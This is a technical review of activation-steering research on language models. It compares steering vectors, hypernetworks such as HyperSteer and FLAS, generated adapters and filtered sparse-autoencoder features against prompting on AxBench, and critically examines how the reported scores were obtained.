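*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* ran the opposite test, in which the developer wants a concept in the answer but the user asks the model to leave it out. The table gives ordinary AxBench overall scores, averaged over 50 concepts. The vectors use learned factors and were trained with a preference objective.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
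|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Every token, full factor | 0.737 | 0.847 | 0.925 |
| Every token, 80% of the factor | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.716 |
| Every token, half the factor | 0.049 | 0.171 | 0.141 |
| Prompt-only | 0.457 | 0.601 | 0.775 |

Prompting almost completely failed on all three models. It did no better on the 2B model than on the 32B, so a large model's skill at following instructions can't fully explain the failure. Even a small model can follow a clear request to leave something out.

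At half strength, the vectors were hardly better than prompting. As described earlier, full strength lowers accuracy. The 9B model scored 4.2% on the arithmetic test at the full factor, compared with 20.8% at 80% of the factor and 59.1% at half. Wu and colleagues did not run arithmetic or knowledge tests with negative factors, so their robust suppression may also lower accuracy.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests steering methods against user messages that are adapted step by step to remove an added AxBench concept. Prompting kept 26% of its concept rating on Qwen2.5-3B and 19% on SmolLM3-3B. LoRA was also among the most fragile methods even though it changes the model's weights, so intervening inside the model doesn't guarantee robustness. DiffMean kept a larger share of its rating, but its rating was low to begin with.

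Prompting is sometimes more robust. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions that call for a concept, and it kept 85% of its rating in the same test. That figure fell to 33–42% when they used the model's gradients to search for inputs that would remove the concept, a method ordinary users can't apply.

### Which rules the vector suppresses

Results for the 20 rules varied widely. On Gemma-3-12B, the vectors were good at stopping the model from answering in a particular language and from using emojis or exclamation marks. They were bad at suppressing the passive voice, the past tense and blank lines between paragraphs.

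In one successful example, the user wrote in capital letters and asked for instructions on wrapping a present, also entirely in capitals. The steered model introduced its answer as a guide "using all capital letters" but wrote the guide in normal sentences. The vector changed how the model wrote without changing how it interpreted the request.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a vector learns more from behaviour that is unusual for the model. An answer in Spanish differs from an ordinary English answer at every word, so the training pair shows clearly what to change. Ordinary answers already contain blank lines and past-tense verbs, so training pairs for those concepts have much less contrast. Suppression is also easier when the model already avoids the concept by default. Without the push towards Spanish, the model returns to English, but to avoid blank lines it has to change its usual layout.

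The scoring programs probably make the difference look larger than it is. A single passive verb, past-tense verb or blank line counts as full presence of the behaviour and brings the overall score down to 0. A vector that removed nine out of ten past-tense verbs from a long answer would therefore score no better than one that removed none. The programs score emojis and exclamation marks more leniently, with one or two emojis counting as partial presence and each exclamation mark adding only half a point to the concept rating. Subtraction may also make tense harder to suppress, since removing only the projection worked better in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*.

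## Hypernetworks that write a steering vector from a description

Every trained vector described so far needed its own examples and training run. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs parameters for another network, can replace these separate runs. The developer gives it a description such as "terms related to apple trees", and it returns a steering vector without further training.

HyperSteer, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2025, learns to write a steering vector from a description by training on AxBench's 16,000 concepts. It scores about as well as prompting on concepts from its training set, but about 0.15 points lower on new concepts, which are the reason for building such a network.

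### From a description to a vector

HyperSteer starts from a copy of the model it will steer, so it doesn't have to learn English from scratch. The description passes through the copy's layers, where each token can draw on the tokens before it, so the final token's vector at the last layer can reflect the whole description. A small added network, an MLP, converts this vector into a steering vector v with as many dimensions as the residual stream.

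Each training example consists of a description, a user's instruction and an answer that contains the concept. HyperSteer produces v from the description, adds it to the original model's activations at layer 20 and computes the language-modelling loss on the example answer. The original model's weights stay frozen, but the gradient passes back through them to v and then updates the weights of the copy and the MLP. The training set has 72 instructions for each of 16,000 concepts, or about 1.15 million examples.

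A much simpler network shows how this can produce useful vectors for new descriptions. Suppose a list of numbers z, of length 1, represents the description, and the network only multiplies it by a matrix M:

v = Mz

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to v, and η the learning rate. A training step changes M by −η·g·zᵀ, which moves v by −η·g. For a second description, represented by z₂, the same step moves the vector by

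−η·(z · z₂)·g

Suppose z represents a description of pear trees, z₂ represents one of apple trees, and z · z₂ is 0.8. A training step on pear trees then moves the apple-tree vector 80% as far as the pear-tree vector, in the same direction. The vector for Java code, whose description has a dot product of zero with z, doesn't move. Separately trained vectors can't share training in this way. HyperSteer's network is nonlinear, but it also uses one set of weights for all concepts, so training on one concept can help with others that have similar descriptions.

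### Three versions of HyperSteer

Sun and colleagues compare three versions, which differ in what the network receives besides the description.

The description-only version takes only the concept description as input, so it returns the same vector whatever the user asks. The vector has length 1, and its strength at test time is based on the largest detection value for the concept, as in ReFT-r1.

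The second version appends the user's prompt to the description and processes both as one text. Given a description about apple trees, it can return different vectors for a question about bicycle tyres and a request for a recipe.

The third version uses cross-attention. The original model processes the user's prompt, and the hypernetwork takes as input the model's activations at layer 20, where the steering vector will later be added. Each layer of the hypernetwork has an extra module that scores how well each token of the description matches each token of the prompt. For each description token, the module converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If "trees" scores 0, 1 and 3 against "mend", "bicycle" and "tyre", the weights are 4%, 11% and 84%. The module uses these weights to average the prompt's information, then adds the result to the running vector for "trees".

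The matching seems less precise than this example suggests. Sun and colleagues plotted the attention weights and found that all the description's tokens tended to attend to the same few tokens of the prompt. The network may be extracting a rough summary of the request instead of matching each part of the concept to a suitable part of the prompt.

In the second and third versions, a concept's vector depends on the prompt, so researchers have no single direction to inspect. They can't compute which words "the apple-tree vector" makes more likely, use it to detect apple trees in other texts, or publish it in a dictionary like the one for ReFT-r1. But the vector stays the same from token to token within one answer.

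Sun and colleagues generated 2,500 vectors with the cross-attention version, using ten concepts with 250 prompts each, to see how much the vectors vary. Vectors for the same concept had high cosine similarity, so each concept still has its own approximate direction. Vectors for different concepts were also more alike than in the description-only version, which the researchers attribute to shared wording and structure in the prompts. Averaging a concept's vectors over many prompts would give one direction to inspect, but would lose the network's adjustments to each prompt.

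### Scores on held-in and held-out concepts

AxBench normally tests a trained method on the concepts it was trained for, using new instructions. For a hypernetwork, these are held-in concepts. Sun and colleagues added 500 held-out concepts, whose descriptions the network had not seen. Methods that train one vector per concept can't be tested on these, because they need examples of each concept to train on. Prompting can, because the language model that writes the steering prompt needs only the description.

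All the scores below are for layer 20.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

HyperSteer is "on par with steering-via-prompting" according to the paper's abstract, but "falls slightly behind" according to its body. The abstract's description fits the held-in scores, where the cross-attention version leads prompting by 0.011 and 0.016 points. These leads are too small to count as wins, because if individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, the difference between two averages of 2,500 answers has a standard error of about 0.02.

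On held-out concepts, HyperSteer trails by 0.154 points on the 2B model and 0.157 on the 9B, which is a larger gap than "slightly" suggests. The new concepts don't seem harder in themselves, because prompting scores a little higher on them than on the old ones, so HyperSteer's drop must come mostly from having to generalise to new descriptions.

HyperSteer's held-out scores of 0.608 and 0.934 are still impressive for a steering method, and it achieved them without any examples of the concepts it was steering towards. Wu and colleagues' plain vectors, each trained with the language-modelling objective on examples of its own concept, scored 0.568 and 0.788 at the same layer, and their RePS vectors scored 0.606 and 0.892. HyperSteer did have the advantage of adapting its vector to each prompt.

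HyperSteer does much worse when it is given only the concept description, without the user's prompt. This version scores 0.373 on new concepts for the 2B model, about half of prompting's score. On the 9B model it scores 0.633, about the same as ReFT-r1, which is trained on each concept separately. One network can evidently learn to produce thousands of usable fixed vectors, but most of HyperSteer's success depends on access to the user's prompt.

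How the network receives the prompt also matters. The second and third versions both get the same description and request, but the third, which uses cross-attention, scores 0.128 points higher on held-out concepts for the 2B model and 0.174 higher for the 9B. This is probably because it has access to the activations it is about to change, while the second version has to predict the original model's activations from the text alone.

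Layer 20 is late in the 2B model, where fixed vectors do badly. Cross-attention might compensate by relating the concept to the request before the vector is added, which would leave less of that work for the original model's layers. If this were the main benefit, the gain over the description-only version should be larger on the 2B model than on the 9B, where layer 20 is near the middle. But the held-out gain was smaller on the 2B model, at 0.235 points compared with 0.301 on the 9B. A test at layer 10 of the 2B model would give a clearer answer.

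### More concepts in training

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of different sizes, from 10 concepts up to all 16,000. Its held-out score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of concepts n:

score ≈ a + b·log n

Each doubling of the training set adds about the same number of points. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 concepts helps about as much as going from 10 to 20, although it requires 8,000 new concepts instead of 10. Cross-attention was the best of the three versions at every size.

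This relationship allows a rough estimate of how many concepts HyperSteer would need to match prompting on the 2B model. Going from 10 to 16,000 concepts takes about 10.6 doublings. If the score started at zero, it rose by 0.608 / 10.6 ≈ 0.057 points per doubling. At that rate, closing the remaining gap of 0.154 points would take about 2.7 more doublings, for a total of over 100,000 concepts. This is a lower bound, because a score that started above zero would have risen more slowly.

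The estimate depends on the trend continuing and on the extra concepts being as useful as the first 16,000. Sun and colleagues note that their concepts can be no better than the SAE labels they come from. They expect more complex and difficult concepts to improve the network, and suggest collecting some from people.

### Initialisation, depth and training target

Sun and colleagues also varied the design of HyperSteer on the 2B model. To save computation, they trained each variant for only one pass through the data and tested it on ten concepts.

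| Variant | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| *Cross-attention* | | |
| Random starting weights | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| Pretrained starting weights | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| 2 layers | 0.707 | 0.549 |
| 4 layers | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| 8 layers | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 20 layers | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| *Description only* | | |
| Language-modelling loss | 0.517 | 0.340 |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.511 | 0.375 |

Starting from the model's pretrained weights helped, as expected, but it helped more with held-in concepts (0.132 points) than with held-out ones (0.041). This is surprising because general knowledge of language should be most useful for understanding new descriptions. However, the pattern could easily be chance, since ten concepts with ten instructions each give at most 100 answers and the standard error is about 0.07.

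Increasing the network's depth from 2 to 20 layers added 0.026 points on held-in concepts and 0.074 on held-out ones, which would fit the idea that a deeper network interprets unfamiliar descriptions better. These differences are also small compared with the noise, but the scores rise at every step in both tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Most of the held-out gain came between 2 and 4 layers, so a much smaller network might do almost as well.

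The last two rows compare two ways to train the description-only version. Instead of learning from example answers, the network can learn to copy vectors that ReFT-r1 has already found. If v is the network's output and w is the ReFT-r1 vector, the reconstruction loss is

loss = 1 − cos(v, w) + ‖v − w‖²

The first part of the loss measures the difference in direction, and the last term measures the squared distance between the two vectors. Because both vectors have length 1 here, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(v, w), and the loss simplifies to 3(1 − cos(v, w)), which depends only on direction. For example, an output of (0.6, 0.8) for a target of (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and a loss of 1.2.

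Training the network to reconstruct ReFT-r1 vectors and training it with a language-modelling loss gave similar scores, and Sun and colleagues chose the language-modelling loss. Reconstruction is less practical because it requires a finished ReFT-r1 vector for every training concept. It also gives the network only one target per concept, so it can't teach the network to adapt a vector to the prompt.

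Sun and colleagues also trained HyperSteer on answers written by Gemma-2-2B itself. It steered less well than when trained on the usual answers from GPT-4o-mini, a larger model, perhaps because Gemma's answers were worse. GPT-4o-mini is also AxBench's judge, and the researchers suspect that it may give higher scores to text in its own style. Such a bias could distort the comparison with prompting throughout the benchmark, because trained methods learn from GPT-4o-mini's answers while a prompted Gemma model answers in its own style.

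### Steering in several steps

HyperSteer adapts its vector to each prompt but still adds the same vector at every token. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, drop this restriction. Their method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), also works from a description, but its output depends on the current activation as well. It moves each activation in a few small steps and computes a new direction before each one:

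hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · u(hₖ, tₖ, c)

Here u is the trained network, c is the description and tₖ = kT/N is the time at step k. N is the number of steps, and T is the total flow time, which acts as the steering factor. The standard setting is N = 3 and T = 2, so each step moves the activation by two thirds of the network's output. The table follows an invented activation that starts at (1, 1).

| Step | Network output | Change | New activation |
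|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (1.5, 3) | (1, 2) | (4, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (4, 5) |

One full-length step in the first direction would have ended at (7, 1). If the network returned the same output for every activation and time, all the steps would point the same way and FLAS would be ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

The network is a single transformer layer. Its cross-attention runs in the opposite direction to HyperSteer's, so each activation in the conversation attends to the tokens of the description. Jin and colleagues train it with the language-modelling objective and a random flow time between 0.5 and 2, much as Wu and colleagues sampled steering factors. They also penalise similar directions for different concepts, because the network may otherwise converge early to one direction for all of them. Removing the penalty lowered the held-out score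 on the 2B model from 1.015 to 0.932.

Trained on the 16,000 concepts, FLAS had higher reported scores than both HyperSteer and prompting.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS's score drops by only 0.01 points on new concepts with the 2B model and 0.07 with the 9B. It also used T = 2 for every concept, while most AxBench scores use the best factor for each concept.

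FLAS's lead over prompting is less certain, because Jin and colleagues copied the scores for prompting and HyperSteer from earlier papers. They let FLAS write up to 256 tokens per answer, while AxBench's limit is 128. A longer answer has more room to include the concept and still address the question, so prompting might have scored higher with the same limit. The held-out concepts also differ, because AxBench hasn't published its list and Jin and colleagues drew their own 100 at random.

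On the 9B model, the lead over prompting is only 0.022 points. For the 2B model, they estimate that the average score on a sample of 100 concepts is usually within 0.04 points of the true average. If the 9B scores vary as much, the two methods are tied there. The 2B lead of 0.253 points is far too large to come from sampling error, but it could shrink in a test with equal answer lengths.

The held-out concepts may also be less new than they seem, because they all come from the same collection of SAE labels as the training concepts, and many of those labels overlap. Jin and colleagues' examples include both "numbers and their related formatting in data representation" and "numerical references or identifiers". If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network needs to generalise only a little.

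None of AxBench's three ratings measures whether an answer is true, so a method can gain points when the model makes things up. In one of the examples, the steered 2B model had to explain why stars are hard to see in the city and include numerical references. It mentioned "181,000 artificial lights" in the night sky and $1,200 in environmental damage, figures that look invented. Its answer scored 1.2, while a prompted answer without such numbers scored 0.

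Several steps clearly help FLAS but don't seem to be required for good steering, although Jin and colleagues conclude from their analysis that effective steering requires curved paths that vary from token to token. A version with a single step scored 0.837 on held-out concepts, above the copied prompting score, compared with 0.970 for two steps and 1.015 for three. The paths did bend in a ten-step version, where the early steps pointed in very different directions from the later ones. They also varied between tokens in the standard three-step version, where the total changes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29.

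### An independent comparison

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested HyperSteer and FLAS under the same conditions as prompting, with equal answer lengths. The table shows how much each method raised the overall score above the unsteered model's on 50 concepts, with one steering strength per method.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.844 | 1.028 |
| RePS | 0.633 | 0.879 |
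| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.854 |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 0.913 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.449 | 0.576 |

Prompting clearly outperformed both hypernetworks, even though they had been trained on these concepts. FLAS also lost most of its advantage over HyperSteer, leading by 0.03 points on the 2B model and trailing by 0.06 on the 9B.

The test doesn't refute the original results, because both networks trained on only 500 concepts instead of 16,000, and HyperSteer had only four layers. In Jin and colleagues' scaling experiment, FLAS overtook the copied prompting score on held-out concepts between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts, so we would expect a network trained on 500 to fall short. With 500 concepts, however, hypernetworks don't seem to be consistently better in quality than vectors trained separately with RePS. Repeating the comparison with all 16,000 concepts would show whether FLAS beats prompting.

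### Learning from activations or preferences

HyperSteer and FLAS both learn from example answers, using the language-modelling objective. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, train their network on the activations themselves. They record the activations of a model on many texts, pair each one with a description such as "Be helpful", and teach the network to turn random noise into activations that fit the description. During training, the network receives a mixture of noise a₀ and a real activation a₁,

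aₜ = (1 − t)·a₀ + t·a₁

and has to predict the direction from one to the other, a₁ − a₀. This technique, flow matching, is also used to generate images.

UniSteer takes an activation from the running model and moves it part of the way back towards noise, using a description of the current text. It then moves the activation forward again, using a description of the desired behaviour. Moving the activation further back replaces more of its original content. One description can contain several requirements, such as "Be concise and harmless", so users don't need to add separate vectors that may interfere with each other.

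UniSteer scored highest for expressing personality traits on all three models that Shi and colleagues tested. Its results are less useful for judging the gap to prompting, because Shi and colleagues did not compare it with a written instruction, only with other activation methods and the unsteered model. Their AxBench test used only ten concepts. They trained the network on a random part of the benchmark's training data and did not describe a separate set of held-out concepts, so the test also doesn't clearly show how well UniSteer handles new descriptions.

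*MetaSteer* (2026) is closer to the preference objectives that improved single vectors. It changes the model's attention according to the instruction and the concept, using small trained adapters instead of a steering vector. It trains one set of adapters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from AxBench's large concept collections. The training and test sets share instructions but not concepts. This isolates the effect of new concepts but makes the internal test easier than HyperSteer's, where the instructions are also new.

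MetaSteer uses the ordinary DPO loss, including the frozen reference model that Wu and colleagues blamed for BiPO's poor results. Training HyperSteer or FLAS with the RePS loss, with everything else unchanged, would be more informative. RePS improved separately trained vectors by 0.04 to 0.10 points on Gemma-2, and a similar gain would close part, but probably not all, of HyperSteer's held-out gap.

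### Generating adapters from text

A larger group of systems uses the same idea to generate LoRA adapters, the small additions to a model's weights. *Parametric Skills* (2026) shows the basic procedure. A frozen text encoder turns the description of a skill, s, into a list of numbers, and a hypernetwork H turns this list into the matrices A and B for each adapted layer:

z = encoder(s)

(A, B) = H(z)

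The developer then loads the matrices into the model. As with HyperSteer, the original model stays frozen during training while gradients flow through it to the hypernetwork, which then needs only one forward pass for each new description.

Generating an adapter is harder than generating a vector because the output is much larger. A steering vector for Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers. A rank-4 adapter for one square weight matrix of that width has 2 × 4 × 2,304 = 18,432, and adapting one such matrix in each of the 26 layers takes about 480,000, 208 times as many as the vector. *SHINE* (2026) lists the size of the output as one of three main difficulties. The other two are translating the meaning of a text into precise weights and doing so quickly enough to compete with ordinary fine-tuning.

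The systems handle these difficulties differently. According to *LatentSkill* (2026), Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 system by Charakorn and colleagues, uses one small shared network that takes the task, layer and type of weight matrix as inputs. Generative Adapter instead starts from the model's activations on the text, as HyperSteer's cross-attention version does with the prompt, but needs a separate generator for each layer. *Zhyper* (2025) splits its hypernetwork into simpler factors.

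*MoEGen* (2026) makes the adapter depend on the user's input, much as HyperSteer makes its vector depend on the prompt. For each input, it selects a few short codes from a collection and uses them to guide a shared hypernetwork. Adding codes doesn't require storing a complete adapter for each one.

*LatentSkill* also studies the effects of combining generated adapters and of multiplying an adapter by a number to control its strength. The multiplier has the same purpose as a steering factor. In *vSFT* (2026), a hypernetwork turns a supervisor's ordinary-language comments on an agent's work into weight changes while the agent is in use. The paper also notes that all such systems let developers store and edit the description as text and generate the adapter only when they need it.

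Developers built most of these systems to teach a model a task, a document or a skill, not to work an unrelated concept into an answer, as AxBench requires. The systems show that hypernetworks can generate more than a single vector, but not how the adapters they generate would compare with prompting on AxBench. Sun and colleagues suggest LoRA and ReFT adapters as a possible next step for HyperSteer, but given LoReFT's mixed results against single vectors, a larger output wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

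## Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by their effect on output

Features from sparse autoencoders averaged only 0.165 on AxBench. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute much of this weakness to how people choose features. A feature's label describes the input texts that activate it, but amplifying the feature can produce output that doesn't match the label.

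Arad and colleagues measure each feature's effect on the output and discard those with little effect. On Gemma-2-9B, the features that passed their strictest filter scored about 1.5 times as high as unfiltered features in the same setup. But discarding a feature also removes its concept from the test, so the filtered score covers fewer concepts than the scores of rival methods.

### The "primary" and "hair" features

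Two features show the difference. In both cases the model continues the words "She saw a" while Arad and colleagues amplify one feature.

| Steering factor | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A woman in the distance, dressed in black | The same sentence |
| Medium | A teacher who taught her son | A girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess |
| High | "School" over and over | "Hair" over and over |

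The first feature is active when the model reads the word "primary". At a high factor, it makes the model write "school" repeatedly, as if "primary" had just appeared and "school" naturally came next, although its label would suggest that it steers towards "primary" itself. Arad and colleagues call this an input feature. The "hair" feature is an output feature. At a suitable factor, it makes the model mention hair in a normal sentence.

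They count the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect. That seems a little strict, since a teacher fits the subject of primary schools. The feature may influence the topic without producing the word, and a measure that counts particular words will miss this.

### The logit lens and the input score

To sort features into these types, Arad and colleagues need to know which words each feature points to. They use the logit lens, the same tool that Wu and colleagues applied to trained vectors. A transformer predicts the next token by normalising the final vector of the residual stream and taking its dot product with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does this to a feature's direction d as if d were the final vector:

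logits = Uᵀ · LN(d)

U holds the output vectors and LN is the model's last normalisation step. Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and the output vectors are (1, 2) for "hair", (2, −1) for "wedding" and (−1, 0) for "tyre". Without normalisation, their dot products with d are 2.2, 0.4 and −0.6, so "hair" ranks first for this feature. Arad and colleagues keep the 20 tokens with the highest values, a list they write as ℓ.

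The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. For each feature they take between 20 and 100 passages from Neuronpedia and find the token in each where the feature is most active. If T is the collection of these tokens,

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82, so about four in five of the tokens that activate it most strongly are also words that its weights point to. The "hair" feature scores 0, so none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are words that its weights point to.

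### The output score

The logit lens skips all the layers between the feature and the end of the model, so its list is only a prediction of what the feature will do. The output score tests that prediction. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature with a large steering factor of 10. They then find the token in ℓ that the model now ranks highest as the next word. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they compute

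P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

For example, Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Suppose the best token on the list is the model's third choice, with a probability of 0.3. Then

P = (1 − 3/256,000) × 0.3 = 0.999988 × 0.3 ≈ 0.299996

The rank changes the result by about four millionths. It has little effect on the score of any feature that passes a filter, because the token at rank r has a probability of at most 1/r. Even at the lowest threshold that Arad and colleagues use, 0.0001, the token must be among the top 10,000, and the rank then lowers P by at most 4%. The output score is therefore effectively the probability of one word. After a neutral prompt, most concept words start with a probability near zero, so the second term is usually negligible and a single run of the model is enough.

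The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81, while the "primary" feature has 0.000005. The score separates these two features clearly, but it is measured only on the next word, at a steering factor that may be far too strong for fluent text. A feature that can only make the model repeat "hair" would therefore score as well as one that also works at a moderate factor. The score also doesn't depend on the feature's label. It measures whether a feature promotes the words its own weights point to, which may have little to do with the concept a developer is looking for.

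### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In roughly the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Features around the middle often score low on both.

Some of this pattern follows from how the model is built. Gemma 2 uses the same table of token vectors to read words and to predict them. An early feature that responds to "primary" probably lies close to the vector for that word, so the logit lens will return "primary" too. Arad and colleagues cite the coherent word lists in layers 0 and 1 as evidence that the logit lens works there. The lists seem to identify what those features respond to, but that doesn't mean they accurately predict how the features affect the output 25 or 40 layers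 later.

A feature in an early layer may therefore score low because it does nothing useful, or because it changes the output in a way that the list doesn't reflect. The second possibility matters because trained steering vectors generally did better at the earlier of AxBench's two layers. The output score favours features that push specific words almost directly into the output, and these are most common near the end of the model.

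### Features with high input and output scores

Most features are high on at most one of the two scores. The few that are high on both often behave more like the "primary" feature than the "hair" feature.

| Feature | Top word on its list | Word that appears in the steered text |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | have | been |
| Layer 17 | long | term |
| Layer 18 | contact | lenses |
| Layer 20 | missions | statement |

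In each case, the model continues a familiar phrase whose first part is missing. The words "lenses" and "statement" are also among the feature's top 20 tokens, so they can produce a high output score even though the main concept never appears.

To check this more widely, Arad and colleagues measured how often the generated word and the feature's top word occur next to each other in ordinary text. They used pointwise mutual information:

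PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

If "contact" and "lenses" occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 8. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher PMI, whatever their output score. Features with a high output score and a low input score had negative PMI on average, largely because the generated word was the top word itself, and words seldom follow themselves.

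These results suggest a filter with two conditions, a high output score and a low input score. The AxBench experiment applied only the first.

### Filtering and generation success

Arad and colleagues first tested the filter on short continuations. They steered the model with each feature after 50 neutral openings such as "The news mentioned", generating up to 20 tokens each time, and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared. Generation success is the average count per text. They tried 12 steering factors for each feature, excluded those with a count above 3 to avoid repetitive text, and chose the one with the best ratio of generation success to perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another model, so it rises when steering makes the text incoherent.

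Without a filter, generation success averaged about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

Part of the gain comes from moving to later layers. Using only layers 16 to 25 of the 2B model and 24 to 41 of the 9B raised the average to about 0.8 without any filter. Within these layers, the strictest filter again raised it to about 1.1 to 1.4, so the output score adds information beyond depth.

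However, the filter and the test use the same 20 tokens. A feature passes the filter if it makes one of these tokens likely after one neutral opening, and it succeeds in the test if these tokens appear in the text that follows 50 neutral openings. The result shows that a single run of the model predicts longer text reasonably well, but it can't show that the text expresses the concept in the feature's label.

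### The AxBench results

AxBench is a better test of this because its judge checks the output for the labelled concept. Arad and colleagues used the 1,000 concept-feature pairs for layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B and averaged the scores of the features above each threshold.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
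| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 31 the average rises slightly and steadily. At layer 20 it drops from the 0.001 threshold to the 0.01 threshold, then rises by 0.208 at the last step. This unevenness could mean that so few features pass the strictest thresholds that a handful of good ones can change the average.

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the SAE scores in AxBench. That figure reflects both their filter and a different test setup. They also tested the features without the filter, so the two effects can be separated.

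| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, no filter | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.166 |
| New setup, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 | 0.340 |
| New setup, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 | 0.508 |
| Gain from the setup | 0.102 | 0.247 | 0.175 |
| Gain from the filter | 0.253 | 0.083 | 0.168 |

Filtering accounted for most of the improvement at layer 20 but only a quarter of it at layer 31, or about half on average. Compared with unfiltered features in the same setup, filtered features scored 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31.

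### Why unfiltered features scored higher

Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered features did better because the sampled instructions were different, or because a language model's ratings are unstable. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. But the appendix also describes a different order of averaging, which raises every score.

AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five scored answers, then take the harmonic mean. The order can change the score if, for example, one answer talks only about weddings and ignores the question about a tyre, while another explains how to mend the tyre and never mentions weddings.

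| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second answer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the ratings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

AxBench's rule gives this pair a score of 0, while averaging the ratings first gives it 1.2, even though neither answer does what the developer wanted. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's rule, because the harmonic mean is concave. It gives a higher score whenever good ratings for different criteria come from different answers, which is common in steering.

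The choice of instructions may also have raised the scores. AxBench takes its instructions from AlpacaEval for every concept. Arad and colleagues used AlpacaEval only for concepts about code, with arithmetic problems from GSM8K for mathematical concepts and the Dolly dataset for text. An answer to an arithmetic problem may contain a mathematical concept without any steering.

Another difference, the way steering factors were chosen, probably worked against the SAE features. AxBench chooses each factor by the judge's scores, while Arad and colleagues used generation success and perplexity. If a feature's 20 tokens don't match its label, their procedure optimises the strength for the wrong words. They also replaced the model's activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, instead of only adding the feature's direction to the original. No experiment changes these details one at a time,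 so their separate effects are unknown.

### Comparison with trained methods

The paper takes its scores for rival methods from AxBench, which used its own instructions, judge and scoring rule. At layer 31, the filtered features score 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scores 0.401, and Arad and colleagues describe the filtered features' score as the best among representation-based methods. But their unfiltered features were within 0.014 of ReFT-r1. If the new setup raised ReFT-r1's score by even half as much as it raised the SAE's, ReFT-r1 would be ahead.

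The paper states that at layer 20 the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance. That percentage is their score of 0.546 divided by LoRA's 0.602, but the best method in the same group was ReFT-r1 with 0.630, and the filtered features reach 86.7% of that. LoRA can't be the intended comparison, because at layer 31 it scored 0.580, well above the 0.470 that the paper describes as the best.

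Arad and colleagues call the filtered features "competitive with supervised methods" in the preprint, but make a stronger claim in the abstract of the conference version, where they write that filtering leads to "matching the performance of existing supervised methods". Neither result on AxBench shows that the filtered features match supervised methods, because the methods were never scored under the same conditions.

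### The discarded concepts

The methods are also averaged over different concepts, which is an even larger obstacle to comparing them. When the filter rejects a concept's feature, it doesn't look for a replacement, so the concept drops out of the sparse-autoencoder average. The averages for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting still include all 500 concepts. The paper doesn't report how many concepts remain at each threshold.

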